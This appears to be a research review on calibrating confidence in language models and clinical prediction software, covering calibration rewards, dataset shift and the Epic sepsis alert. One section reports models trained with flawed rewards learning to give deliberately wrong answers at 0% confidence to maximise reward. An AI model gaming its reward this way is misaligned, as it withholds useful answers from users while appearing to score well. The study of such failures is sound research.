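Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the written figure count. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

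R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score for that answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p, and it is then p². The model therefore gains by stating its confidence accurately and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if it can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, and it states those chances accurately, its average reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 100% confidence in the first would reduce its average reward to 0.20.

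The incentive to find better answers is weak on hard questions. Improving an answer's chance of being correct from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, either improvement adds 0.10.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, so that the text often lacked the answer. The model learned to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a confidence figure. The table compares this model with the same model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, using different sources for the confidence figure.

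| Training and source of the figure | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, written figure | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second 7B model as judge | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, written figure | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

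The two training methods produced similar accuracy on HotpotQA, 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the calibration reward. The calibration error in the first row is what the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward would get by stating 100% confidence every time, since it answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. Token probabilities were best at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, but they were almost as overconfident as the first row. Temperature scaling would probably have removed much of that error, but the comparison does not include it.

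The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. Asking the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with a calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

The results were less impressive in mathematics, where the new reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 but the separate judge did equally well and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other question sets the ECE was 0.21, which is still a large error. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%.

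### Rewards that backfire

The first term of the reward is essential because a model rewarded only with −(q − y)² can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to do this. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B with 13 reward functions on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, and repeated some runs on two other small models. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on the HotpotQA version with paragraphs missing.

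| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If an honest answer has probability p of being right, doubling the penalty changes its best expected reward from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On such questions, the model gets a higher expected reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. As expected, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions. By the end of training, Qwen sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some users might prefer that to a poor guess, but they would also lose answers that had a 40% chance of being right.

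A bad incentive did not always change behaviour. The doubled penalty barely lowered accuracy on one mathematics set but reduced it to roughly zero on the other. Even a reward that is safe according to the theory lowered accuracy on the easy problems of the second set from 53% to 33%.

Tan and colleagues also varied how heavily a reward penalized overstated confidence relative to understated confidence. Heavier penalties for overstatement generally produced less overconfident models, so developers have some control over whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on one mathematics set, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results.

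### Figures that cluster near the top

Reinforcement learning can reward only confidence figures that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also had high figures.

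If a model writes "95%" on 99 of 100 occasions, training almost never reveals what "30%" would have earned. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes value i, u_i the expected calibration reward for that value, and J the average over all values. The training signal that makes value i more or less likely is then

π_i (u_i − J)

A confidence figure that the model rarely writes gets a weak training signal, even if it would be a good one. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. The model had moved its usual figures closer to its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

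Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of *supervised fine-tuning*, or training on example texts, before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program calculates the share of right answers.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result (1 or 0). If the model is right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which still average 60%.
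3. The program selects equal numbers of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns the confidence figures from all the selected answers but the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it does not learn to imitate mistakes.

The team trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics sets and eight sets of general questions. Adding CalibSFT before the same reinforcement learning cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. Adding CalibSFT before four other reinforcement-learning methods also improved calibration and ranking, and average accuracy rose slightly.

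Most of the gain on general questions is in calibration, and users would still have trouble telling which answers to doubt. On those questions, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning made confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts work, after it has an answer, or both. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two figures estimate different things and so need different training targets. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the target should be the share of its attempts that succeed. Afterwards it has a particular answer, so the target should be whether that answer is right. If six of ten attempts at a question succeed, the target for the early figure is 60% in all ten, while the target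 for the later figure is 100% in the six that succeeded and 0% in the four that failed.

The reward combines the usual point for a right answer, a point for correct formatting, and a squared-error term for each figure. When the team trained everything together from the start, the early figures again clustered at a handful of values. So they first trained the early figure alone, for 400 of the 500 training steps with a 7B model and for 100 steps with a 30B model.

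Both Cohere models were trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The next table gives the ECE of the confidence figure stated after reasoning. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, TriviaQA contains general trivia, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts. The middle column for each model shows the results of training with the reward of Damani and colleagues.

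| | 7B: right-or-wrong | 7B: one figure | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: right-or-wrong | 30B: one figure | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The mathematics results probably make every method look slightly better than it is, because the team used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. The team did not use the other three sets for that choice, so they are better evidence. On GPQA and TriviaQA, CALIBER had the lowest ECE of the seven methods at both model sizes. On SimpleQA, it had the lowest for the 7B model and the second lowest for the 30B model.

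Low calibration error did not always mean that a model's confidence was useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The 7B model's AUROC on GPQA was 0.585, not far above chance. The 30B model also remained very overconfident on SimpleQA. It answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.399 suggests that its average stated confidence was roughly 45%.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to check whether matching them mattered. ECE rose on all three outside sets for both models, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA for the 30B model. But the 7B model did slightly better on mathematics with the swapped targets.

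The models revised their early confidence figures only slightly. On the outside sets, the 7B model's confidence rose by about 5 points on average when its answer was right and fell by about 4 when it was wrong. Most of the final figure therefore seems to reflect the question rather than the particular answer.

### Self-knowledge or a manner of speaking?

A confidence figure written by a model might reflect some internal evaluation of the answer, or it might be a habit of wording picked up from human text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* lists the second possibility among the limits of self-reported confidence.

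The best evidence for an internal evaluation comes from Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who examined the open model Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. A signal that influences the rating appears at the line break straight after the answer, before the model has to give a rating. When the researchers copied the internal state at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions did not produce the same drop.

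The rating also reflected information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly concludes that written and token-based figures each capture only part of a richer internal signal. The additional information does not necessarily make the rating more accurate. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability.

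An internal evaluation could still rely on cues that any capable observer would notice, such as how hard the question looks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) criticises calibration research for confusing self-knowledge with knowledge of the subject. One way to separate the two is to test whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct.

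In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's errors from either its own internal states or those of another model reading the same question. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all questions, a model's own states gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 75% to 80% of questions, so one model's chance of success was a good guide to the other's. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own states gave an advantage of around 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This suggests that a model's internal states hold some private information about whether it has retrieved a fact, but not about whether its calculation will succeed.

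The confidence figures that models write do not fully use that information. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared stated confidence with how famous the subject of a question was and with whether the model had answered correctly before. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.31) than with earlier correctness (0.21). Claude's correlations were about equal, at 0.38 for fame and 0.39 for earlier correctness. For obscure subjects, earlier correctness explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states is mixed.

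Training can make a confidence figure much more accurate without making it a general error detector. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models, each with an added probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' written confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's figure correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics held out of training, although part of the improvement may come from replacing the written figure with a probe.

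The researchers then compared the trained figure with accuracy and with *output consistency*, which is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's figure had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics further from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The same pattern held across the models. They had learned how often they were right on questions like those in training, but on other questions the figure mostly measured how consistent their answers were.

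If a model is good at a subject, the answers it gives consistently are usually right, so consistency is a useful guide to accuracy. It fails when the model reliably picks the same wrong option, because the model's internal state can look the same as when it is right. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it almost always chose a wrong answer on many of them.

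## Does stated confidence stay accurate when conditions change?

Developers check and correct a system's confidence figures on cases collected before it went into use. The figures can later become wrong even if the software stays the same, because they depend partly on the mix of cases in that collection, and the mix can be different in use.

### How a calibrated figure becomes wrong

Label shift is the simplest case. Suppose sepsis software is calibrated on a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, and it gives one patient a score of 50%. The patient's readings have raised the odds of sepsis from 1:9 to 1:1, so they must be nine times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it. On a second ward, where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the same readings raise the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, a risk of about 15.5%, but the software still shows 50%.

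For a score s, an old rate π and a new rate π′, the corrected odds are

s/(1 − s) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

In this example, the correction multiplies the odds of every score by 9/49, so a score of 90% becomes 62% and a score of 10% becomes 2%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But under a rule such as "call the doctor at 50%", doctors using the uncorrected scores would now be called to patients whose risk is as low as 15.5%.

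The correction requires the old rate, the new rate and the assumption that cases with each outcome look the same as before. A hospital may not know the new rate until it has diagnosed enough patients. If the new rate is 4% but someone enters 2%, the corrected score will be 15.5% instead of 27%.

Covariate shift can also make stated confidence inaccurate when that confidence is right only on average. For example, a vision system might state 70% confidence for every pedestrian it reports, but be right 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night. If developers test it on equal numbers of day and night images, it will be calibrated on that test. If a delivery company then uses it for driving that is 90% at night, it will be right only 54% of the time. A system that stated 90% confidence by day and 50% at night would have stayed calibrated.

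That repair does not work for concept drift. Suppose a new virus gives many patients without sepsis the same readings as the patient on the first ward, so that those readings are now only three times as common in septic patients as in others, rather than nine. Even if the sepsis rate is still 10%, that patient's score should now be 25% instead of 50%. Other readings may have changed by a different factor or not at all, so no single multiplier can correct all the scores, and the patients may no longer be in the right order. The old records do not show these changes, so the hospital needs new cases with known outcomes.

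### Corrections that stop working

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google measured whether neural networks' stated confidence stays accurate when the data change. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also tested a text classifier on newsgroup topics missing from its training data. For a model that predicts ad clicks, they replaced some entries in the test records at random.

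As the photographs became more distorted, accuracy fell and calibration error rose for every method. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on clean or slightly distorted photographs, but its calibration error rose steeply with stronger distortion. On the altered advertising records, it had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network. Most methods also gave high confidence to images outside the categories the network had learned, for which every possible answer was wrong.

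Those networks were small by current standards, but temperature scaling has the same weakness in language models. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects. They applied temperature scaling to each model twice, once with the number T fitted to general questions and instructions, and once with T fitted to questions like those in the test. The table shows the ECE.

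| | No correction | T fitted to other data | T fitted to matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Using the T from other data worsened calibration for two models and improved it for two, and a user could not have known in advance which would happen. When T came from matching questions, the same simple method improved calibration for all four. Lost calibration can therefore be repaired, provided someone has questions with known answers from the new setting.

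Jin and colleagues also tried to avoid the need for matching questions by training the models to spread their probabilities more evenly. This reduced the calibration error of all four models on the unfamiliar questions, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The CALIBER models were trained to write better confidence figures, but they still depended on familiar material and were much worse calibrated on obscure facts than on mathematics.

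In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) measured how much less accurate a confidence correction becomes when it is fitted on one set of questions and used on another. Their correction needs no answer key. A model answers each practice question twice, and the correction adjusts the confidence figure to match how often the two answers agree. They applied it to token probabilities and to a score from a small predictor trained on the model's internal state. The next table gives the average ECE when the practice and test questions came from the same set and when they came from different sets. Nine reasoning models answered the mathematics questions, and six of them also answered the general questions.

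| | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | General questions, same set | General questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

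The first two rows and the last barely change because those methods are not fitted to the practice questions. Correcting token probabilities cut their error by more than half when the practice questions matched the test questions. When they did not match, the correction still reduced error on general questions but increased it on mathematics questions.

A change of language did less harm. The researchers split mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance languages, then fitted the correction on one group and tested it on another. The correction lowered the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.135 to 0.081.

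### When confidence no longer separates right from wrong

Temperature scaling and the correction for a new sepsis rate both keep cases in the same order of confidence. If right answers no longer have higher confidence than wrong ones, neither method can restore that difference. Refitting can then at best give every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy, which would still warn users if that average was low.

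Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, observed such a loss in software that picks out the names of people, organisations and places from text. They trained two kinds of model on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings and tested them on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and tweets on general topics. One was a tagger that labels each word, based on an older language model called BERT. The other was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model that writes out a list of names. The table shows how well confidence signals separated right extractions from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

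| | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger, probability of its labels | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, probability of the name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, agreement among five more outputs | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The two confidence signals that worked best on filings ranked last on both news and tweets. A developer who chose a signal by testing on filings would have picked the tagger's, which declined the most on the other sources. But the tagger still found names more accurately than Qwen on news, with an F1 of 38.3 against 22.6. F1 is a score out of 100 that rewards both finding names and avoiding false ones. On tweets the two were about equal, with the tagger at 24.1 and Qwen at 26.7. The decline in the tagger's signal therefore does not by itself make Qwen the better choice.

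The shift was large, since the tagger's F1 on filings had been 70.3. Yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was no higher on news (0.071) or tweets (0.074) than on filings (0.102). About 39% of the names it extracted from news were right, and an ECE of 0.071 means its average confidence was within about 7 points of that. The tagger's confidence had fallen by roughly the right amount overall, but it was a poor guide to which names were wrong. Reporting only ECE would have hidden this failure, though ECE is imprecise on so few sentences.

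Qwen's whole-output probability probably failed because it includes the brackets and labels that Qwen uses to format its list. Once Qwen has learned the format, those tokens have a probability close to 1 whatever the text is about. On tweets, the average probability for the whole output stayed above 0.9 even when the extraction was wrong. Counting only the tokens of the name raised the AUROC on tweets from 0.626 to 0.721. So a different signal can recover some of the ability to distinguish correct extractions from wrong ones, which refitting the old signal can't do.

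The loss matters most to people who want to automate the confident cases and check the rest. On filings, Qwen made errors in 34.3% of sentences, but in fewer than 2% of those in the top 40% by name probability. On news, keeping only a small share of the most confident sentences reduced the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%. On tweets, the error rate was about 95%, and no signal could be used to identify a reliable group large enough to be useful.

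### Harder medical questions

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of letting a model look up documents only when it is unsure. Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three sets, and its confidence was the gap between the probabilities of its top two options. On US medical licensing questions, its accuracy was 72.2% and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.781, where 0.5 is chance. On questions about health and biology, accuracy was 80.8% and the AUROC was 0.891. On specialist questions with ten options, accuracy was 14.8% and the AUROC was 0.506.

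Looking up documents raised accuracy on the specialist questions to 26.0% but made little difference on the other two sets. Confidence was therefore least informative on the set where deciding whether to look something up mattered most. The best of several attempted corrections reached an AUROC of 0.507. One correction, which gave more weight to questions resembling the licensing exam, cut the AUROC on health and biology questions from 0.891 to 0.160.

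A model that is right 14.8% of the time, when guessing would be right 10% of the time, has few answers it could justifiably be confident about, so an AUROC near 0.5 is not surprising. Results are more informative for five newer and larger models, which wrote a confidence rating for each of 200 questions per set.

| | Licensing exam: accuracy | Licensing exam: AUROC | Specialist: accuracy | Specialist: AUROC |
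|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

She and colleagues count all five models as confirming their result, but only the first three gave useful ratings on the exam to begin with. DeepSeek's and Kimi's were already close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The exam figures are also rough, because the models were so accurate that they made few errors (DeepSeek made eight). The specialist figures rest on many more errors. GLM-5.1 answered 45% of the specialist questions correctly, far more than guessing would give, but its ratings were hardly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

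### Different wording, different answers

Confidence figures also stay mostly stable when users phrase the same request differently. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods of producing a confidence figure on 11 language models. Each question stayed fixed while the instruction around it appeared in ten wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On the two question sets with the fullest results, written confidence had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points across wordings, compared with 11 points for the least stable method. Rewording an instruction is a much smaller change than moving from company filings to tweets.

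Another, less welcome reason for the steadiness is that confidence depends little on which answer the model gives. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, written confidence differed by only 3 to 7 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. One probe reads only the question, so it gave every answer to a question the same confidence. It still had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82 on one set of factual questions.

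A simulation in the paper shows how that can happen. Questions vary evenly in difficulty, and the confidence figure for each answer is the chance of getting that question right. The figure is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83, although it contains no information about the particular answer. If a change in conditions made a model answer questions wrongly that still looked easy, such a figure would probably stay high.

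### What held up best

The methods that degraded least under shift use several predictions for the same case. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, an *ensemble* was usually best. Developers build one by training several networks separately from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the average is less extreme when the input is unfamiliar. The researchers used ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Extra size does not seem to explain the gain, because a single network with twice as many filters, the units that detect visual patterns, did no better than the ordinary network under medium or strong distortion. A different method did best on handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working on larger problems.

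For language models, the equivalent is agreement among repeated answers. Zollo and colleagues found that agreement among 100 answers had the lowest calibration error under all three kinds of shift, with an error of 0.045 across languages. Using only five extra answers, Zheng and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.10 to 0.12 on filings, news and tweets, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for name probabilities. However, name probabilities were better at ranking and need no extra computation, whereas generating five more answers takes six times as much computation.

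Agreement among a model's answers is a poor guide to confidence when the model repeats the same mistake. On news and tweets, the extractions on which Qwen's outputs agreed most were often wrong, although agreement was fairly well calibrated at lower levels. A rule that automatically accepted only the extractions with the highest agreement would therefore select the cases where agreement was least reliable. On the specialist medical questions, agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.522, where 0.5 is chance.

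The size of the shift matters more than the choice of method. Confidence stayed accurate under new instructions but lost some accuracy with new languages and with a move from filings to news. It was of little use when a model trained on filings was given tweets, and for most models it was also of little use on specialist questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a system should first check whether the incoming text is too unlike its training data, and use its confidence in individual answers only if it isn't.

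### The sepsis alert, during the pandemic and after

These failures are much harder to tell apart in a working hospital, where nobody knows the right answers in time. The alert that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020 came from Epic Systems, a US maker of medical records software. Hundreds of hospitals used the alert. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this first version used fixed weights to combine a patient's data, so it could not adapt to a new mix of patients.

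Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. At the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied in 2021, the share of patients with an alert kept rising, from 21% in the third week to 23% in the fourth and fifth weeks.

The drop in routine patients can explain only part of this. Even if all of the 35% fall in patient numbers had been patients without an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to only 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker or ill in a different way. Many of the extra alerts were right if these patients had sepsis more often. But if they had a viral fever that resembled sepsis, the relationship between the readings and sepsis had changed, and adjusting for a new sepsis rate would not have helped.

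*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* favours the second explanation. One of its authors chaired the committee that switched the alert off, so the judgement is well informed, but the letter gives no count of false alerts. Its checklist recommends that hospitals recalibrate the model, and retrain it if necessary, when a disease becomes more or less common. When a new disease appears, the options include switching the model off temporarily. Wong and colleagues note that even correct alerts might have misled staff, because hospitals had designed their response to the alert around bacterial sepsis.

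*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) also reports that outside evaluations of the sepsis model's first version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several Epic models generally discriminated less well in practice than in the company's own figures, and that results varied widely between hospitals.

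Slower changes can also degrade such models. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more septic patient and raised seven more false alarms than it had in its original period, a change nurses would not have seen in any single week.

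Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently beside the new one. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Local tuning may account for some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model and addressed known design flaws, so the study can't isolate the effect of tuning.

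The new scores still mean different things at different health systems. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set the threshold at 37. Of the patients who triggered alerts, 13% had sepsis at Michigan and 25% at Emory. How common sepsis is affects what a score means. Rates at the four systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%, and by the formula above, a calibrated 50% at the highest rate would correspond to 23% at the lowest. But sepsis was more common at Michigan than at Emory, which by itself would have made Michigan's scores higher, so something else must have lowered them, perhaps the model's weaker discrimination there.

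This evaluation covers 2023 to 2025, when sepsis rates at all four systems stayed close to their historical levels, so it is good evidence that the new version works better in ordinary times but weak evidence about how it would perform in conditions like those of spring 2020. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

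## Can performance be projected for conditions not yet met?

A hospital may want to know how often its sepsis alerts will be right next month. It may already be treating a new kind of patient and have their readings but no confirmed diagnoses. It may have only a description of the change, such as a plan to open a cancer ward. Or nobody may have anticipated the change, just as most people who built hospital software before 2020 did not anticipate COVID-19.

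Most research deals with cases where a hospital already has readings from the new patients. The software's average confidence on those patients is by itself a poor projection of its performance, because confidence often becomes miscalibrated when conditions change. Other methods combine the new readings with old cases whose outcomes are known.

### Reweighting old results

Suppose developers tested a vision system on 1,000 labelled images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. It was right on 95% of the day images and 70% of the night images, so its overall accuracy was 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. A delivery company plans to use it where 40% of the driving is at night. If its accuracy by day and by night stays the same, its projected overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

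The general method, *importance weighting*, gives each old test case a weight equal to how common such cases are in the new conditions divided by how common they were in the old ones:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

projected accuracy = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the system got case i right and 0 if it did not. Each day image gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each night image gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4.

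The projection is less certain than the original test result because it depends heavily on only 100 night images. From sampling error alone, the standard error is about 0.8 points for the original 92.5% and about 1.9 points for the projected 85%. If the test had included no night images, reweighting would have been impossible. The weights themselves are hard to estimate when the conditions are described by dozens of patient readings rather than just day or night.

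Reweighting by x assumes covariate shift. Under label shift, the weights should be P_new(y)/P_old(y) instead.

### Counting the confident cases

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that needs no weights. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled cases from the old conditions that were not part of its training, and record its accuracy, say 90%.
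2. Find the threshold that 90% of those cases exceed in confidence, say 0.62.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled new cases.
4. Use the share of new cases above 0.62 as the projected accuracy. If 78% of them are above it, the projection is 78%.

Some right answers fall below the threshold and some wrong ones above it, and the threshold is set so that these two groups are equal in size on the old data. The projection is accurate if they stay equal on the new data. The confidence figures therefore don't have to be calibrated, but the model must become less confident as it makes more errors. If it makes new mistakes with high confidence, the projection will be too high.

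Garg and colleagues compared this method with others on images and text. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between projected and actual accuracy. For all methods, the researchers first corrected the model's confidence figures with temperature scaling on old data. The reweighting method grouped cases by the model's confidence, and the thresholded method used a score that is high when the model puts most of its probability on few answers.

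| New data | Average confidence | Reweighting | Disagreement between two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of the same categories | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other places and years | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Altered or newly collected photographs of familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
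| Photographs of new kinds of animal in the same categories | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence had the smallest error in every row. But its error nearly tripled when the photographs showed kinds of animals missing from the training data, which is when a user would most need a projection.

### Using agreement between models

For the disagreement column in the table, developers train two models on the same data from different random starting points and use the share of new cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. This method fails when both models make the same mistakes. The two models in the Amazon test started from the same pretrained language model, which may explain why the method did so badly there.

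A more elaborate version uses a pattern that often appears when researchers test many models on old and new data. If they plot each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data, and rescale both, the points lie close to a straight line. Agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line. Nobody needs the right answers to measure agreement, so developers can find the line from agreement and then use it to convert a model's known accuracy on old data:

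Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

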